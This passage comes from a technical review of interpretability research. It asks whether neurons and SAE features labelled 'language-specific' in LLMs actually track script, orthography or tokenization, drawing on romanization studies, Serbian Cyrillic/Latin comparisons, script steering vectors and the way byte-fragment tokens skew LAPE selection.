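One of Verma and colleagues' comparisons suggests that script is too broad an explanation. Their two romanized versions both use Latin letters and differ only in diacritics. If the units tracked script as such, the two versions should have produced much the same lists, but these overlapped only slightly more than the native and romanized lists did. This is further evidence that the units depend on orthography, as Verma and colleagues argue, but orthography includes more than script. The spellings mēṁ and mem share a script but differ in individual characters and in the tokens that contain them.

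Separating these factors would take texts that change one and keep the others. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used such a design to study why transliteration helps multilingual models. It compared ordinary spelling with romanization, phonemic transcription and substitution ciphers to estimate how much shared script, tokens and phonology each contribute. Romanization gave the best results in 11 of 12 settings. The study measured performance on language tasks and did not look at individual units, but a cipher would be useful for that too. Replacing each letter in a Spanish text with another Latin letter keeps the script and grammar but changes the tokens. If the Spanish list then changed as much as the Hindi list does under romanization, a change of script would not be needed to explain the Hindi result. The model probably could not read the ciphered Spanish,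 though, so this test could not separate the effect of tokens from that of familiarity.

### Low overlap beyond the first layers

Verma and colleagues address the objection that their result is only an effect of tokenization. They reply that different scripts inevitably give the model different input vectors, but that the overlap stays low even in the middle layers. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the model converts both spellings into the same form within a layer or two, because the lists for all later layers would then agree.

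This doesn't rule out that units in later layers track tokens. Each layer adds its output to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so information about the original token can persist to the end. The last layers also have to predict the next token, which is different in Devanagari than in Latin letters. A neuron in one of these layers that makes certain Devanagari tokens more likely would be on the native list but not the romanized one.

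The middle layers also have the greatest overlap between the two spellings. A similarity of 0.3 means that lists of equal length share nearly half of their neurons, so it is hard to call them disjoint. But this figure may be based on few neurons. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, so 1 percent of them is about 1,300, or an average of seven per language and layer. The middle layers probably have fewer. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, but only about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th.

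Verma and colleagues also infer from the low overlap that models process different scripts through disjoint subspaces, meaning separate parts of their internal space. The lists cannot show this, because they contain at most 1 percent of the neurons and leave out those active for most languages. Two spellings of Hindi could share nearly all of the other 99 percent. Verma and colleagues do allow for language-neutral components alongside the script-specific ones.

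*RomanLens* (2025) reports evidence that language models encode concepts similarly in native and romanized script. The evidence comes from activation patching, which copies activations from a model's run on one text into its run on another to see how the output changes. This finding is compatible with low overlap among the selected units, since a model could use separate units for a text's form and shared units for its meaning.

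### Whether the models can read romanized text

For their second reply, Verma and colleagues tested whether the models are familiar enough with romanized text to read it. They had the models translate native and romanized sentences into English, with eight example translations in each prompt. They scored the results with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a translation is to a human one. Their lowest scores are so low that they must have used the rescaled version, in which unrelated sentences score about 0.

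| Language | Llama-3.2-1B: native / romanized | Llama-3-8B: native / romanized | Gemma-2-9B: native / romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
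| Marathi | 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.23 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.53 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.19 |

The reply works well for Russian and nearly as well for Bulgarian. Gemma-2-9B translates romanized Russian almost as well as Russian in Cyrillic, so it must recognize most of the words. If its list of Russian-specific units still changes with the script, unfamiliar text is not a good explanation, and many of those units probably don't track Russian as such.

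Verma and colleagues also cite Spanish as a language the models handle equally well in native and romanized text. But Spanish is already written in Latin script, so it can't show that a model understands a language in two scripts. It is also the only language with a higher overlap.

For Japanese and Korean, the table supports the opposite conclusion. Even Gemma-2-9B scores no more than 0.20 on their romanized versions, compared with 0.71 on the native ones. Llama-3.2-1B, the source of most of the main results, scores 0.14 or less on seven of the nine languages. When the overlap is low in these cases, the model may have failed to recognize the language. If so, the low overlap is not evidence against units that track language. The scores may even overstate how well the models understood the text during selection, when they had no example translations.

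The overlap also rises with the models' ability to read the text. It is about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. For lists of equal length, the share of common units therefore doubles from about 20 to 40 percent. Verma and colleagues emphasize that 0.25 is still low and argue that separate processing of scripts is a lasting trait of these models. The increase suggests that overlap is low in the smaller model partly because the text is unfamiliar to it. Two models are too few to tell whether the overlap would keep rising in much larger ones.

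### How far two selections would agree anyway

Because LAPE selects a fixed quota of neurons, a small change in the data can replace some of the selected neurons with others. Researchers usually measure this effect with a split-half baseline. They randomly divide the Hindi sentences into two halves, run the selection on each, and compare the lists. A similarity of 0.11 after romanization would be a very large drop if two halves of the same Devanagari corpus had a similarity of 0.9, but a small one if it were 0.2. Verma and colleagues report no split-half baseline for any model or language.

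Two random selections of 1 percent of the neurons would share 1 percent of their members by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005. The observed 0.11 is far higher, so the native and romanized lists are clearly related. It is unknown how much lower this similarity is than the similarity between two samples of native text.

Baselines from other tasks vary widely. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses SAE features to predict brain activity. In its split-half check, the top 15 features from each half of the material had a similarity of 0.58, meaning 11 of the 15 were the same. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) ranks neurons in RoBERTa, an older language model, by how useful they are for dividing sentences into phrases. The top 1 percent from two different datasets had only 15 to 21 percent of their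 neurons in common, a similarity of about 0.08 to 0.12. That is about as low as the overlap between native and romanized text in Llama-3.2-1B, even though the two RoBERTa datasets used the same script.

LAPE is probably more stable than the RoBERTa ranking. That ranking comes from trained classifiers, which can rely on different neurons each time if several carry the same information, whereas LAPE scores each neuron separately. Half of the FLORES+ sentences together contain at least 10,000 tokens per language. For a neuron that is active on half of those tokens, the standard error of its activation probability is about half a percentage point if the tokens are treated as independent. Because tokens in the same sentence are not independent, the error is perhaps one or two points, which would mainly affect neurons close to a cutoff.

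The overlap of about 0.60 in the shuffling experiment also suggests that the selection procedure is fairly stable. This figure can't replace a split-half baseline, because shuffled sentences contain the same words as the originals and that experiment used two additional corpora. Still, it makes it unlikely that selecting twice would by itself reduce the overlap to 0.11.

### A second list from different comparisons

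In the romanized runs, the languages that LAPE compares with Hindi are also romanized, and a split-half baseline would not account for this. Suppose a neuron is active on 60 percent of Hindi tokens in either script. In the native run, it is active on 1 percent of the tokens in each of the other ten languages, and its entropy is 0.74 nats. In the romanized run, Marathi, Bengali and Urdu look more like Hindi, and the neuron is active on 40 percent of their tokens. Its entropy rises to 1.55 nats, out of a maximum of 2.40. The neuron could then drop off the Hindi list even though its activity on Hindi has not changed.

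It is unclear how often this happens. Verma and colleagues found that neurons selected on romanized text had lower entropies than those selected on native-script text, clearly in Gemma-2-2B and mildly in Llama-3.2-1B. The same was true of neurons selected on both kinds of text. If romanization generally blurred the differences between languages, one would expect higher entropies.

Spanish could provide a more direct check. Its text should be the same in the native run and the version with diacritics, while nine of the other ten languages change. Any difference between the two lists of Spanish neurons must then come from the comparison languages. Verma and colleagues treat Spanish only as an exception to the low overlap, not as a baseline for the other languages.

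The small overlap between LAPE and the distribution-aware method showed that a different scoring rule can greatly change the list of selected neurons even when the text stays the same. In the romanization experiment, the formula stays the same but the languages' activation probabilities and the 95th-percentile threshold change, so the criterion for selecting a neuron differs between runs.

A more direct experiment would take the Hindi neurons found in Devanagari text and, without a second selection, count how often each is active on romanized Hindi, and on English for comparison. In an appendix, Verma and colleagues describe the neurons found only on the native-script list as active only for native-script input. But their procedure shows only that these neurons were not selected for the romanized list, and some may still be active on most of the romanized text.

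## Languages with two scripts, and how models represent script

Romanized text is a poor test of script when the model has rarely seen it. Serbian avoids most of this problem because its speakers write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, a practice linguists call digraphia. Every Serbian Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent (ж becomes ž, and њ becomes nj), so a program can convert a text from Cyrillic to Latin without changing a word, and the result is ordinary Serbian. The two versions of a Serbian sentence activate far more of the same units than one would expect from the romanization experiment.

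### Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and Latin

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the SAE features that Serbian sentences activate in Cyrillic and Latin script. Karne started with 30 English sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate translated all of these into Serbian Cyrillic, and a program converted the Cyrillic to Latin. Karne then ran the Serbian texts through five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and listed the features active at the last token in three or four layers of each model.

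Averaged over all models and layers, the lists for the same sentence in the two scripts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. For lists of equal length, this means that 73 percent of the features were the same. The similarity was 0.47 between a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other, and 0.28 between unrelated sentences in different scripts. The averages hide large differences between small and large models:

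| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, one script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, one script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

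Karne concludes that changing a sentence's script alters its features less than paraphrasing it does, but this is true only of models with at least 4 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a sentence's features are barely more similar to those of the same sentence in the other script (0.50) than to those of an unrelated sentence in the same script (0.48).

The last two rows offer another way to look for script. If a feature were active for all Cyrillic sentences, it would be on the lists of any two of them, but not on both lists if one sentence were in Latin letters. Such features would make unrelated sentences more similar when they share a script. In the smallest model, unrelated sentences that share a script are more similar by 0.06, but in the largest the difference is less than 0.01. The largest model therefore seems to have very few features at the last token that mark the script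 of every Serbian sentence. The features that differ between the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a sentence probably vary from one sentence to the next.

Serbian websites often publish the same text in both scripts, so a model might have learned only which passages belong together. Karne addresses this by comparing sentences with paraphrases in the other script. These pairs are unlikely to have appeared side by side in the training data, yet the model's representations of them are much more similar than those of unrelated sentences.

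### What the last token leaves out

Neither this study nor Karne's larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, specifies what the last token is. The follow-up uses sentences from FLORES+, and the English examples it prints end in full stops. If the Serbian sentences do too, the last token is the same in both scripts.

A shared full stop would raise every figure in the table, because some features respond to full stops in any text. The comparison with unrelated sentences corrects for this, but not for the absence of features that are inactive on a full stop. Features that respond to Cyrillic letters, or to the tokens that contain them, may well be inactive there, in which case the lists would omit the features most likely to differ between the scripts. A full stop is still a good place to look for features that track the language from context, since the token itself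 doesn't indicate the language.

The follow-up also averaged over all tokens. Changing the script still altered the features less than changing the wording, the language or both, but the results varied erratically from layer to layer. Taking the maximum over tokens instead brought nearly all similarities close to 1. The high overlap is therefore probably not specific to the last token, but the exact figures apply only to that token.

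Karne also checked whether the similarity depends on the difference in token count between the two versions. In the first study it did not, and in the follow-up the difference accounted for about 3 percent of the variation. This check covers only the number of tokens, and the words consist of different tokens in the two scripts even when the counts match.

### Changing the script or the language

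The first study covers one language and one family of models, using machine translations of 30 short sentences. The follow-up uses 300 professionally translated sentences and adds Russian. Since Russian uses Cyrillic, Karne could change the language while keeping the script, as well as the reverse.

In Gemma 3 27B, the features active for a Serbian sentence in Latin script and for the same sentence in Cyrillic had an average similarity of 0.73 over all 62 layers. The similarity was 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions of the same sentence, both in Cyrillic. Serbian in Cyrillic was therefore closer to Serbian in Latin script than to Russian, which is the opposite of what would happen if the features mainly reflected script. Some of the gap is due to vocabulary, since translation also changes the words. Even within English, the similarity between a sentence and a reworded version was only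 0.63.

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share neither language, script nor wording, but their similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features must therefore respond to something like the content of the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs, the similarity between the two Serbian scripts was only 0.48, though this was still the highest of the four comparisons. The figure of 0.73 therefore doesn't apply to language models in general.

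### Feature labels in the other script

The follow-up mainly tested whether the labels that language models write for SAE features, such as "Olympic athletes", hold across languages and scripts. Karne took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, and tested features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing content rather than spelling or grammar. If such a feature tracks content, it should also be active on the Serbian translation, so Karne counted a miss whenever it was not.

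In layer 16, features that respond to the same content in English and Russian missed 15 percent of English paraphrases and 21 percent of Serbian sentences, whether written in Latin or Cyrillic letters. In layer 53, they missed 7 percent of the English paraphrases, 26 percent of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 35 percent in Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions differ only in letters and tokens, so script or tokenization affects these features in the later layer. A label that names only the content leaves out this effect.

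Some misses occur because the feature's label is incomplete, not because the feature fails to recognize the labelled concept. Karne inspected 60 misses and found the concept at least partly present in only 58 percent of the sentences. In the rest, the feature had responded to something else in the English and Russian versions. Incomplete labels don't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, because both figures come from the same features and sentences.

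Karne suggests that the gap reflects how much of each script the model saw in training. Serbian makes up about 0.25% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, and a 2016 estimate puts Serbian usage at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The first study assumed the two scripts are about equally common. If the 2016 estimate is right, using Serbian reduces the problem of unfamiliar text but does not remove it.

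### How high and low overlap can both be right

Verma and colleagues found similarities mostly below 0.3 between native and romanized text, and Karne found 0.58 and 0.73, but they compared different sets of units. Verma and colleagues compare only the units that LAPE or SAE-LAPE has selected for telling languages apart, whereas Karne compares all features that are active on a sentence.

An invented example shows how far apart the results can be in one and the same model. Suppose a sentence activates 22 features in each script, which is about the average in one middle layer of Gemma 3 27B, and 19 of them are the same. The two lists have 25 different features between them, so the similarity is

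J = 19 / 25 = 0.76

If the 19 shared features respond to topic or punctuation, they are active for all languages, and a selection score discards them. If each of the other six is active for only one language in one script, the score keeps them. The similarity among the selected features is then 0.

Real language-specific features are rarer than that. Andrylie and colleagues found 540, or about two per language in each layer. A feature can qualify by being active on only a tenth of a language's tokens, so often neither of the two would be active at the last token of a sentence. Even if a change of script replaced all such features, it would hardly lower the overlap that Karne measured.

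Karne's results therefore count against the broad conclusion of Verma and colleagues that models process different scripts through separate subspaces, but not against the narrower finding that the units most specific to a language also depend on how it is spelled.

The follow-up suggests instead that the overlap is low because models rarely encounter romanized text. Model size could also matter, since Karne finds more overlap in larger models, but Verma and colleagues report that the overlap between native and romanized text stays low in their larger models too. None of these studies applied SAE-LAPE to Serbian in each script with the same comparison languages both times. Doing so would help to show how much each explanation contributes. If the two lists of Serbian features still had little in common, unfamiliar spelling could hardly be the main reason for the low overlap.

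### Romanized words in the middle of the model

Even if the two spellings of a word lead to much the same content, the model still has to choose a script when it writes. *RomanLens* reported in 2025 that Latin letters sometimes appear inside the model even when the output is in another script. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to get the token the model would produce if it stopped there.

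When Llama-2 7B translates the French word "porte" ("door") into Hindi, it writes the answer in Devanagari, but in layers 20 to 29 of its 32 layers the logit lens shows pieces of the romanized form, "darwaza". *RomanLens* calls this latent romanization. In Gemma 2 9B, it occurred in six of the seven languages measured, including Hindi, Tamil and Georgian, but not in Chinese.

*RomanLens* detected romanized forms infrequently, so "latent" romanization doesn't seem to be a stage that every Hindi word passes through. The paper counted the cases in which a fragment of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1 in a given layer. The share was at most about 1 percent for the first token of a word and up to about 20 percent for the last token in most languages. In the middle of a word, any substring of the romanized form counted, so some very short fragments may have matched by chance. The logit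 lens also works badly when the tokenizer breaks characters into byte fragments, which can't be read as letters.

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect when models transliterate, or rewrite a word in another script without translating it. The models rewrote Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. Romanized fragments appeared for all five scripts, and more often than in the tasks *RomanLens* had tested. Transliteration depends on how a word sounds, so the fragments may be the model's way of representing pronunciation. Testing whether the model needs them to produce the answer requires intervening on the model, because the logit lens can't show this.

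### A direction for script

Gurgurov and colleagues fed four models 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, in both native script and romanized form. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence and trained a linear classifier to tell the two scripts apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's accuracy rose from near chance in early layers to near perfect in later ones.

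The poor result in early layers is odd, because the two versions consist of different tokens and should be easy to separate from the start. In the Aya-Expanse models, the classifier did well in most layers. Measuring similarity gives a more consistent result, with the two versions of a sentence becoming less similar in later layers in both model families. This fits Karne's finding that the overlap between the Serbian scripts drops sharply near the output.

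The averages also provide a steering vector for each layer:

v = (h_Latin − h_native) / ‖h_Latin − h_native‖

Here h_Latin and h_native are the mean activations for the two scripts, and dividing by the length of their difference gives v a length of 1. Adding a multiple of v to the activations pushes the output toward Latin letters, and subtracting it pushes toward the native script. Adding or subtracting 0.25v in every layer switched the script of most answers in both directions. In one example, the model's answer to a question about time management changed from Devanagari to romanized Hindi but gave much the same kind of advice.

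Gurgurov and colleagues then averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and added the result to the activations for other languages. In most cases, this turned output in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and several other scripts into Latin letters. A vector that encoded only a contrast between two spellings of Hindi or Arabic should not have worked on Greek. Subtracting the vector had a less consistent effect on languages that use Latin script. Polish sometimes came out in Cyrillic, Indonesian in Thai script and French in Arabic script. Subtraction moves the output away from Latin script, but the vector contains nothing that would specify which of the dozens of other scripts to use.

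Speech recognition provides a cleaner test in one respect, because the input has no letters. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied Whisper, a speech-to-text model. The study derived a script vector from Serbian recordings that Whisper had transcribed in both Cyrillic and Latin. The same vector made Whisper transcribe Hindi and Russian speech in Latin letters, with a character-level similarity to standard romanizations of 69 percent for Hindi and 67 percent for Russian. A vector toward Cyrillic worked less well on most languages, and reached 43 percent on Italian. The spoken words were the same with and without the vector, so it must have affected which letters the model chose for the output.

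### Five attention heads

To find where a language model makes this choice, Gurgurov and colleagues looked at attention heads. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Gurgurov and colleagues ran the model on a romanized Hindi sentence, replaced the output of one head at the last token with its output for the same sentence in Devanagari, and measured how the prediction changed. They used the script margin

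m = ln Σ exp(z_t) over native-script tokens − ln Σ exp(z_t) over Latin tokens

where z_t is the score that the model gives to token t as the next token. The margin is the logarithm of the odds of a native-script token against a Latin one, so an increase of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.

A few heads in layers 20 to 30 had large effects, and most had nearly none. Replacing the output of the top five at every generation step switched the answers from Latin script to Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. Replacing it only at the first step switched the script for 36 percent. Replacing smaller subsets of the five mostly failed, and replacing five random heads never worked.

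These results show that the five heads can carry enough information to switch the script when that information comes from a run on Devanagari text. They don't show that the model needs these heads to write Devanagari. When Gurgurov and colleagues set the ten strongest heads to zero, 80 percent of the answers to native-script prompts stayed in native script.

The strongest heads for Hindi and Arabic were largely the same, and replacing their output also switched the script of most answers in Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. The replacement activations for each of these languages came from prompts in that language, so they could supply the particular script, which the Hindi and Arabic vector lacked. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-70B, perhaps because more than ten heads help determine the script.

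### Why Latin and other scripts behave differently

The reverse experiment, moving activations from romanized text into a run on Devanagari, found no dominant heads. Replacing the activations of the top five heads at every step still switched 77 percent of the answers to Latin letters, but replacing them only at the first step switched just 4 percent. Zeroing the ten strongest heads had a similarly one-sided effect, turning 20 percent of the native-script answers into Latin letters but none of the Latin answers into native script.

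Gurgurov and colleagues explain this by treating Latin script as the default. They propose that a model needs a specific signal, carried by a few heads, to write Devanagari or Greek. Without that signal, the model tends toward Latin letters, to which many parts of the network each contribute a little. Copying the heads' output from a Devanagari run adds the signal, while copying it from a romanized run removes the signal but puts little in its place, which makes that intervention less reliable. Latent romanization and the greater success of romanization in Whisper both fit this account. But all of these models learned mainly from text in Latin script, so the default may reflect the training data rather than the scripts themselves. A model trained mostly on Chinese or Russian would be a useful comparison.

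The printed examples suggest that script and language are not fully separate in these interventions. Asked in Marathi for a short story, Llama-3.1-8B writes one in Marathi, but when the patch switches the output to Latin letters, the story is in romanized Hindi. Given a prompt in romanized Marathi, the model answers in romanized Hindi, and the patch changes the answer to Marathi in Devanagari. The evaluation on these additional languages identified only the script, by the range of the characters, so it would count both as successes. The likely reason for the change of language is that romanized Hindi is much more common than romanized Marathi, so a switch to Latin letters makes Hindi the more probable continuation.

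### What a separate script signal means for neuron labels

These results suggest a sixth hypothesis about a Hindi neuron, that it may respond to any non-Latin script. If Hindi is the only language in the sample with a non-Latin script, such a neuron gets the label "Hindi". In Tang and colleagues' set, a neuron like this would be active for Chinese and Japanese and inactive for the other five languages. Its entropy would be about 0.69 nats, low enough that LAPE might well select it for both languages. Testing on Marathi would not reveal the wrong label, because Marathi also uses Devanagari. Greek or Thai would be a better control, since neither shares a script or close ancestry with Hindi.

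Saha and colleagues argue that script can't explain their method for making a language the default, because the method also works for Spanish, and a mechanism that only detected script could not distinguish Spanish from English. This is a good argument about the Spanish features, although they might respond to common Spanish tokens rather than to the language itself. It has little bearing on the Hindi features, because the same selection procedure can find features that respond to word pieces in one language and to Devanagari in another.

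Gurgurov and colleagues also leave open whether language-associated neurons compute the signal that the five heads pass on. Neurons in the last layers could just as well receive that signal and use it to make Devanagari tokens more likely. They would be labelled "Hindi" because they are active throughout ordinary Hindi text, even though the script had been determined earlier in the model.

Patching the heads could help tell these cases apart. One could give the model a romanized Hindi prompt, patch the heads at the first step, and record the Hindi neurons before any Devanagari token appears. Neurons that become active only when the patch moves the prediction to Devanagari would be tracking the output script, since the prompt tokens are unchanged. Neurons that are equally active with and without the patch would be better candidates for tracking Hindi.

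## Token fragments and the share of the vocabulary each language gets

Tokens change whenever the script does, so evidence about script is also evidence about tokens. Tokenizers can also split two languages in the same script very differently, depending on how much of the vocabulary each language gets. Text in a language with many vocabulary entries is split mostly into whole words, while text in a language with few entries is split into pieces that can be smaller than a letter.

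### One letter in three bytes

In UTF-8, the Devanagari letter क ("ka") consists of the bytes E0 A4 95, written in hexadecimal. The Thai letter ก is E0 B8 81, and the Tibetan letter ཀ is E0 BD 80. All three start with E0, as do the letters of Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and several other Asian scripts. If a tokenizer splits these letters into single bytes, a unit that responds to the token E0 will be active on text in any of these scripts. If only one language in a sample uses such a script, the unit would look specific to that language.

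Some samples contain more than one of these languages. Andrylie and colleagues included Hindi and Thai, and Gurgurov and colleagues included Hindi and Tibetan. Including two of these languages helps only if the tokenizer splits their letters about equally often. Under the rule of one half in SAE-LAPE, a feature active on 30 percent of Thai tokens and 10 percent of Hindi tokens would still count as specific to Thai.

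Fragments can also be longer than one byte. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. A tokenizer that starts from bytes might first merge E0 and A4, which begin every basic Devanagari consonant, and later add the third byte of क. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that these intermediate tokens stay in the vocabulary, so E0 A4 can remain a token even though it is an incomplete letter. A unit that responds to this token would be active on Devanagari but not on Thai or Tibetan, and would be hard to distinguish from a unit that responds to the letters.

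Some tokenizers don't allow such tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes byte-level tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, from byte-fallback tokenizers. In a byte-fallback tokenizer, every token is either valid text or a single byte, so E0 A4 could not be a token.

### Hindi letters mostly stay whole

The byte-fragment hypothesis requires a tokenizer that often splits letters. In their 2026 study of script choice, Gurgurov and colleagues note that Llama 2 has single tokens for Devanagari characters, whereas newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's split Devanagari into byte-level pieces. Token counts suggest that Llama 3's tokenizer splits only a minority of Devanagari text this way. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) measured the tokenizer on translated sentences and found 3.76 tokens per word for Nepali, which uses Devanagari, and 1.24 for English. Tokens averaged 4.84 bytes in Nepali and 4.90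 in English.

*Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (2026) warns against comparing bytes per token across scripts, because each Devanagari character takes three bytes. Although the two byte figures are similar, the average Nepali token therefore holds about 1.6 characters and the average English token nearly five. Llama 3 cuts Nepali words into short pieces, but most of these pieces probably contain at least one whole letter.

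Text in other scripts takes far more tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B needs 16.78 tokens per word for Odia, an Indian language with its own script, which is close to one token per byte. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares languages by their token premium, the average number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English translation. For Llama 3, the premium is 1.30 for Chinese in simplified characters, 2.56 for Hindi, 5.85 for Bengali, 8.44 for Telugu and 15.13 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Meta based Llama 3's vocabulary on that of GPT-4, whose premium was 4.83 for Hindi and also 8.44 for Telugu. Meta apparently added many tokens that shorten the encoding of Hindi and hardly any that do so for Telugu.

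Languages that share a script can also differ in how much the tokenizer fragments them. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) reports a byte-fallback rate of 28.5 percent for Llama 3.2 on Sindhi, which uses Arabic script with extra letters that Arabic lacks. If the tokenizer mainly splits those extra letters, a unit that responds to the fragments would look specific to Sindhi even in a comparison with Arabic. Languages in Latin script can be heavily fragmented too. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compared several languages under GPT-4o's tokenizer and found the highest premium, 2.37, for Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, compared with 1.56 for Bengali.

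### How token counts distort activation probability

Because activation probability is a share of tokens, it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, even if the unit does the same thing in every language. Suppose a unit is active exactly once per sentence. If a sentence takes 24 tokens in one language and its translation takes 90 in another, the unit's activation probabilities are

1/24 ≈ 0.042 and 1/90 ≈ 0.011

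The unit looks almost four times as active in the first language. Its entropy over these two languages is 0.51 nats, compared with the maximum of 0.69 for a unit equally active in both.

A unit this inactive would not pass LAPE's threshold. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied LAPE to code, used a threshold of 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. But SAE-LAPE requires only 0.1. A feature that is active on five tokens in every sentence scores 0.21 in the first language and 0.056 in the second, so SAE-LAPE would assign it to the first language alone.

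In a larger sample, this effect is more likely to remove a language from a shared feature than to create a feature for one language. If a feature were active equally often per sentence in every language, Llama 3's premiums would make its activation probability 77 percent of the English value for Chinese and 39 percent for Hindi. The rule of one half would then list the feature under English and Chinese but not Hindi.

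Tokenization also limits which neurons LAPE can find. Some neurons respond to a word only at its last token, once the model has read all the pieces. If f is the number of tokens per word, such a neuron can be active on at most 1/f of the tokens. A neuron that is active on every token except the first of each word has an activation probability of 1 − 1/f. Neither neuron distinguishes languages, but their scores under Llama 3's tokenizer would differ widely:

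| A neuron active on | English | Nepali | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last token of every word | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Every token except the first of a word | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.554, LAPE could not select a neuron of the first type for Nepali or Odia, even one that responded only to words in that language. For languages with short tokens, LAPE can find only neurons that are also active partway through words.

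The second neuron would pass the threshold for Nepali and Odia, but its entropy is probably too high for selection. In a comparison of Odia with English and another language of the same fertility, its entropy would be 0.80 nats out of a maximum of 1.10. English words also sometimes break into pieces, so the neuron doesn't look selective. English text contains almost no byte fragments, however, so a neuron that responds to them could have very low entropy. That makes byte fragments a better candidate than high fertility in general for explaining why a neuron is labeled language-specific.

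LAPE's threshold also affects which fragment-detecting neurons it can select. If each letter takes three one-byte tokens, a neuron that responds only to the byte E0 is active on a third of the tokens, too few to meet the threshold. A neuron that responds to the other two bytes is active on two thirds, which is enough. SAE-LAPE could select either kind of unit.

### The Tibetan neurons of a model that barely reads Tibetan

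Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the high counts of language-specific neurons for non-Latin scripts to orthographic complexity. They based those counts on the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, but they also report counts for larger shares and for other models:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, lowest 1% | Llama-3.1-8B, lowest 5% | Mistral-Nemo, lowest 1% | Aya-Expanse-8B, lowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
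| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 | 1,153 | 1,636 |
| Hindi | 781 | 3,199 | 310 | 459 |
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 | 346 | 702 |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 | 250 | 433 |
| Korean | 556 | 1,484 | 335 | 597 |
| Danish | 431 | 3,344 | 171 | 303 |
| Russian | 394 | 1,546 | 213 | 381 |
| English | 61 | 151 | 32 | 55 |

Tibetan has more than twice as many neurons as Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, although Tibetan has about thirty basic letters and Chinese has thousands of characters. One would expect the opposite if complex orthography were the main reason for the differences between languages. Maltese is also hard to explain this way, since it uses Latin letters with a few additions but has more neurons in this model than Korean, Arabic or Russian.

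Fragmentation explains Tibetan more easily. *IndicGenBench* (2024) measured 19.9 tokens per word for Tibetan, the most of any language it covers, although this figure predates Llama 3.1. If Llama 3 tokenizes Tibetan as it does Odia, most Tibetan tokens are byte fragments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fragments make up 90 percent of the tokens in Tibetan, 10 percent in Hindi, 5 percent in Chinese and none in the other 18 languages. A neuron that is active on 90 percent of all fragments and on no other tokens would have an entropy of 0.50 nats, out of a possible 3.04. LAPE might well select this neuron, and could only label it "Tibetan".

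Tibetan has the most neurons but is the language the model understands worst, which also fits this account. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answered 32 percent of multiple-choice reading questions correctly in Tibetan, where guessing would give 25 percent, compared with 78 percent in Chinese and 67 percent in Hindi. A model can learn which bytes tend to follow each other without understanding the text. It can also learn spelling patterns that way, so a weaker form of the orthographic explanation remains possible.

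The case for byte fragments is weaker for Hindi, because Llama 3 keeps most Devanagari letters whole. In Llama 3, Hindi has a higher premium and more neurons than Chinese, as the fragmentation account predicts, but in the other three models Chinese has more neurons. Whether this contradicts the account depends on how those models' tokenizers split the two languages.

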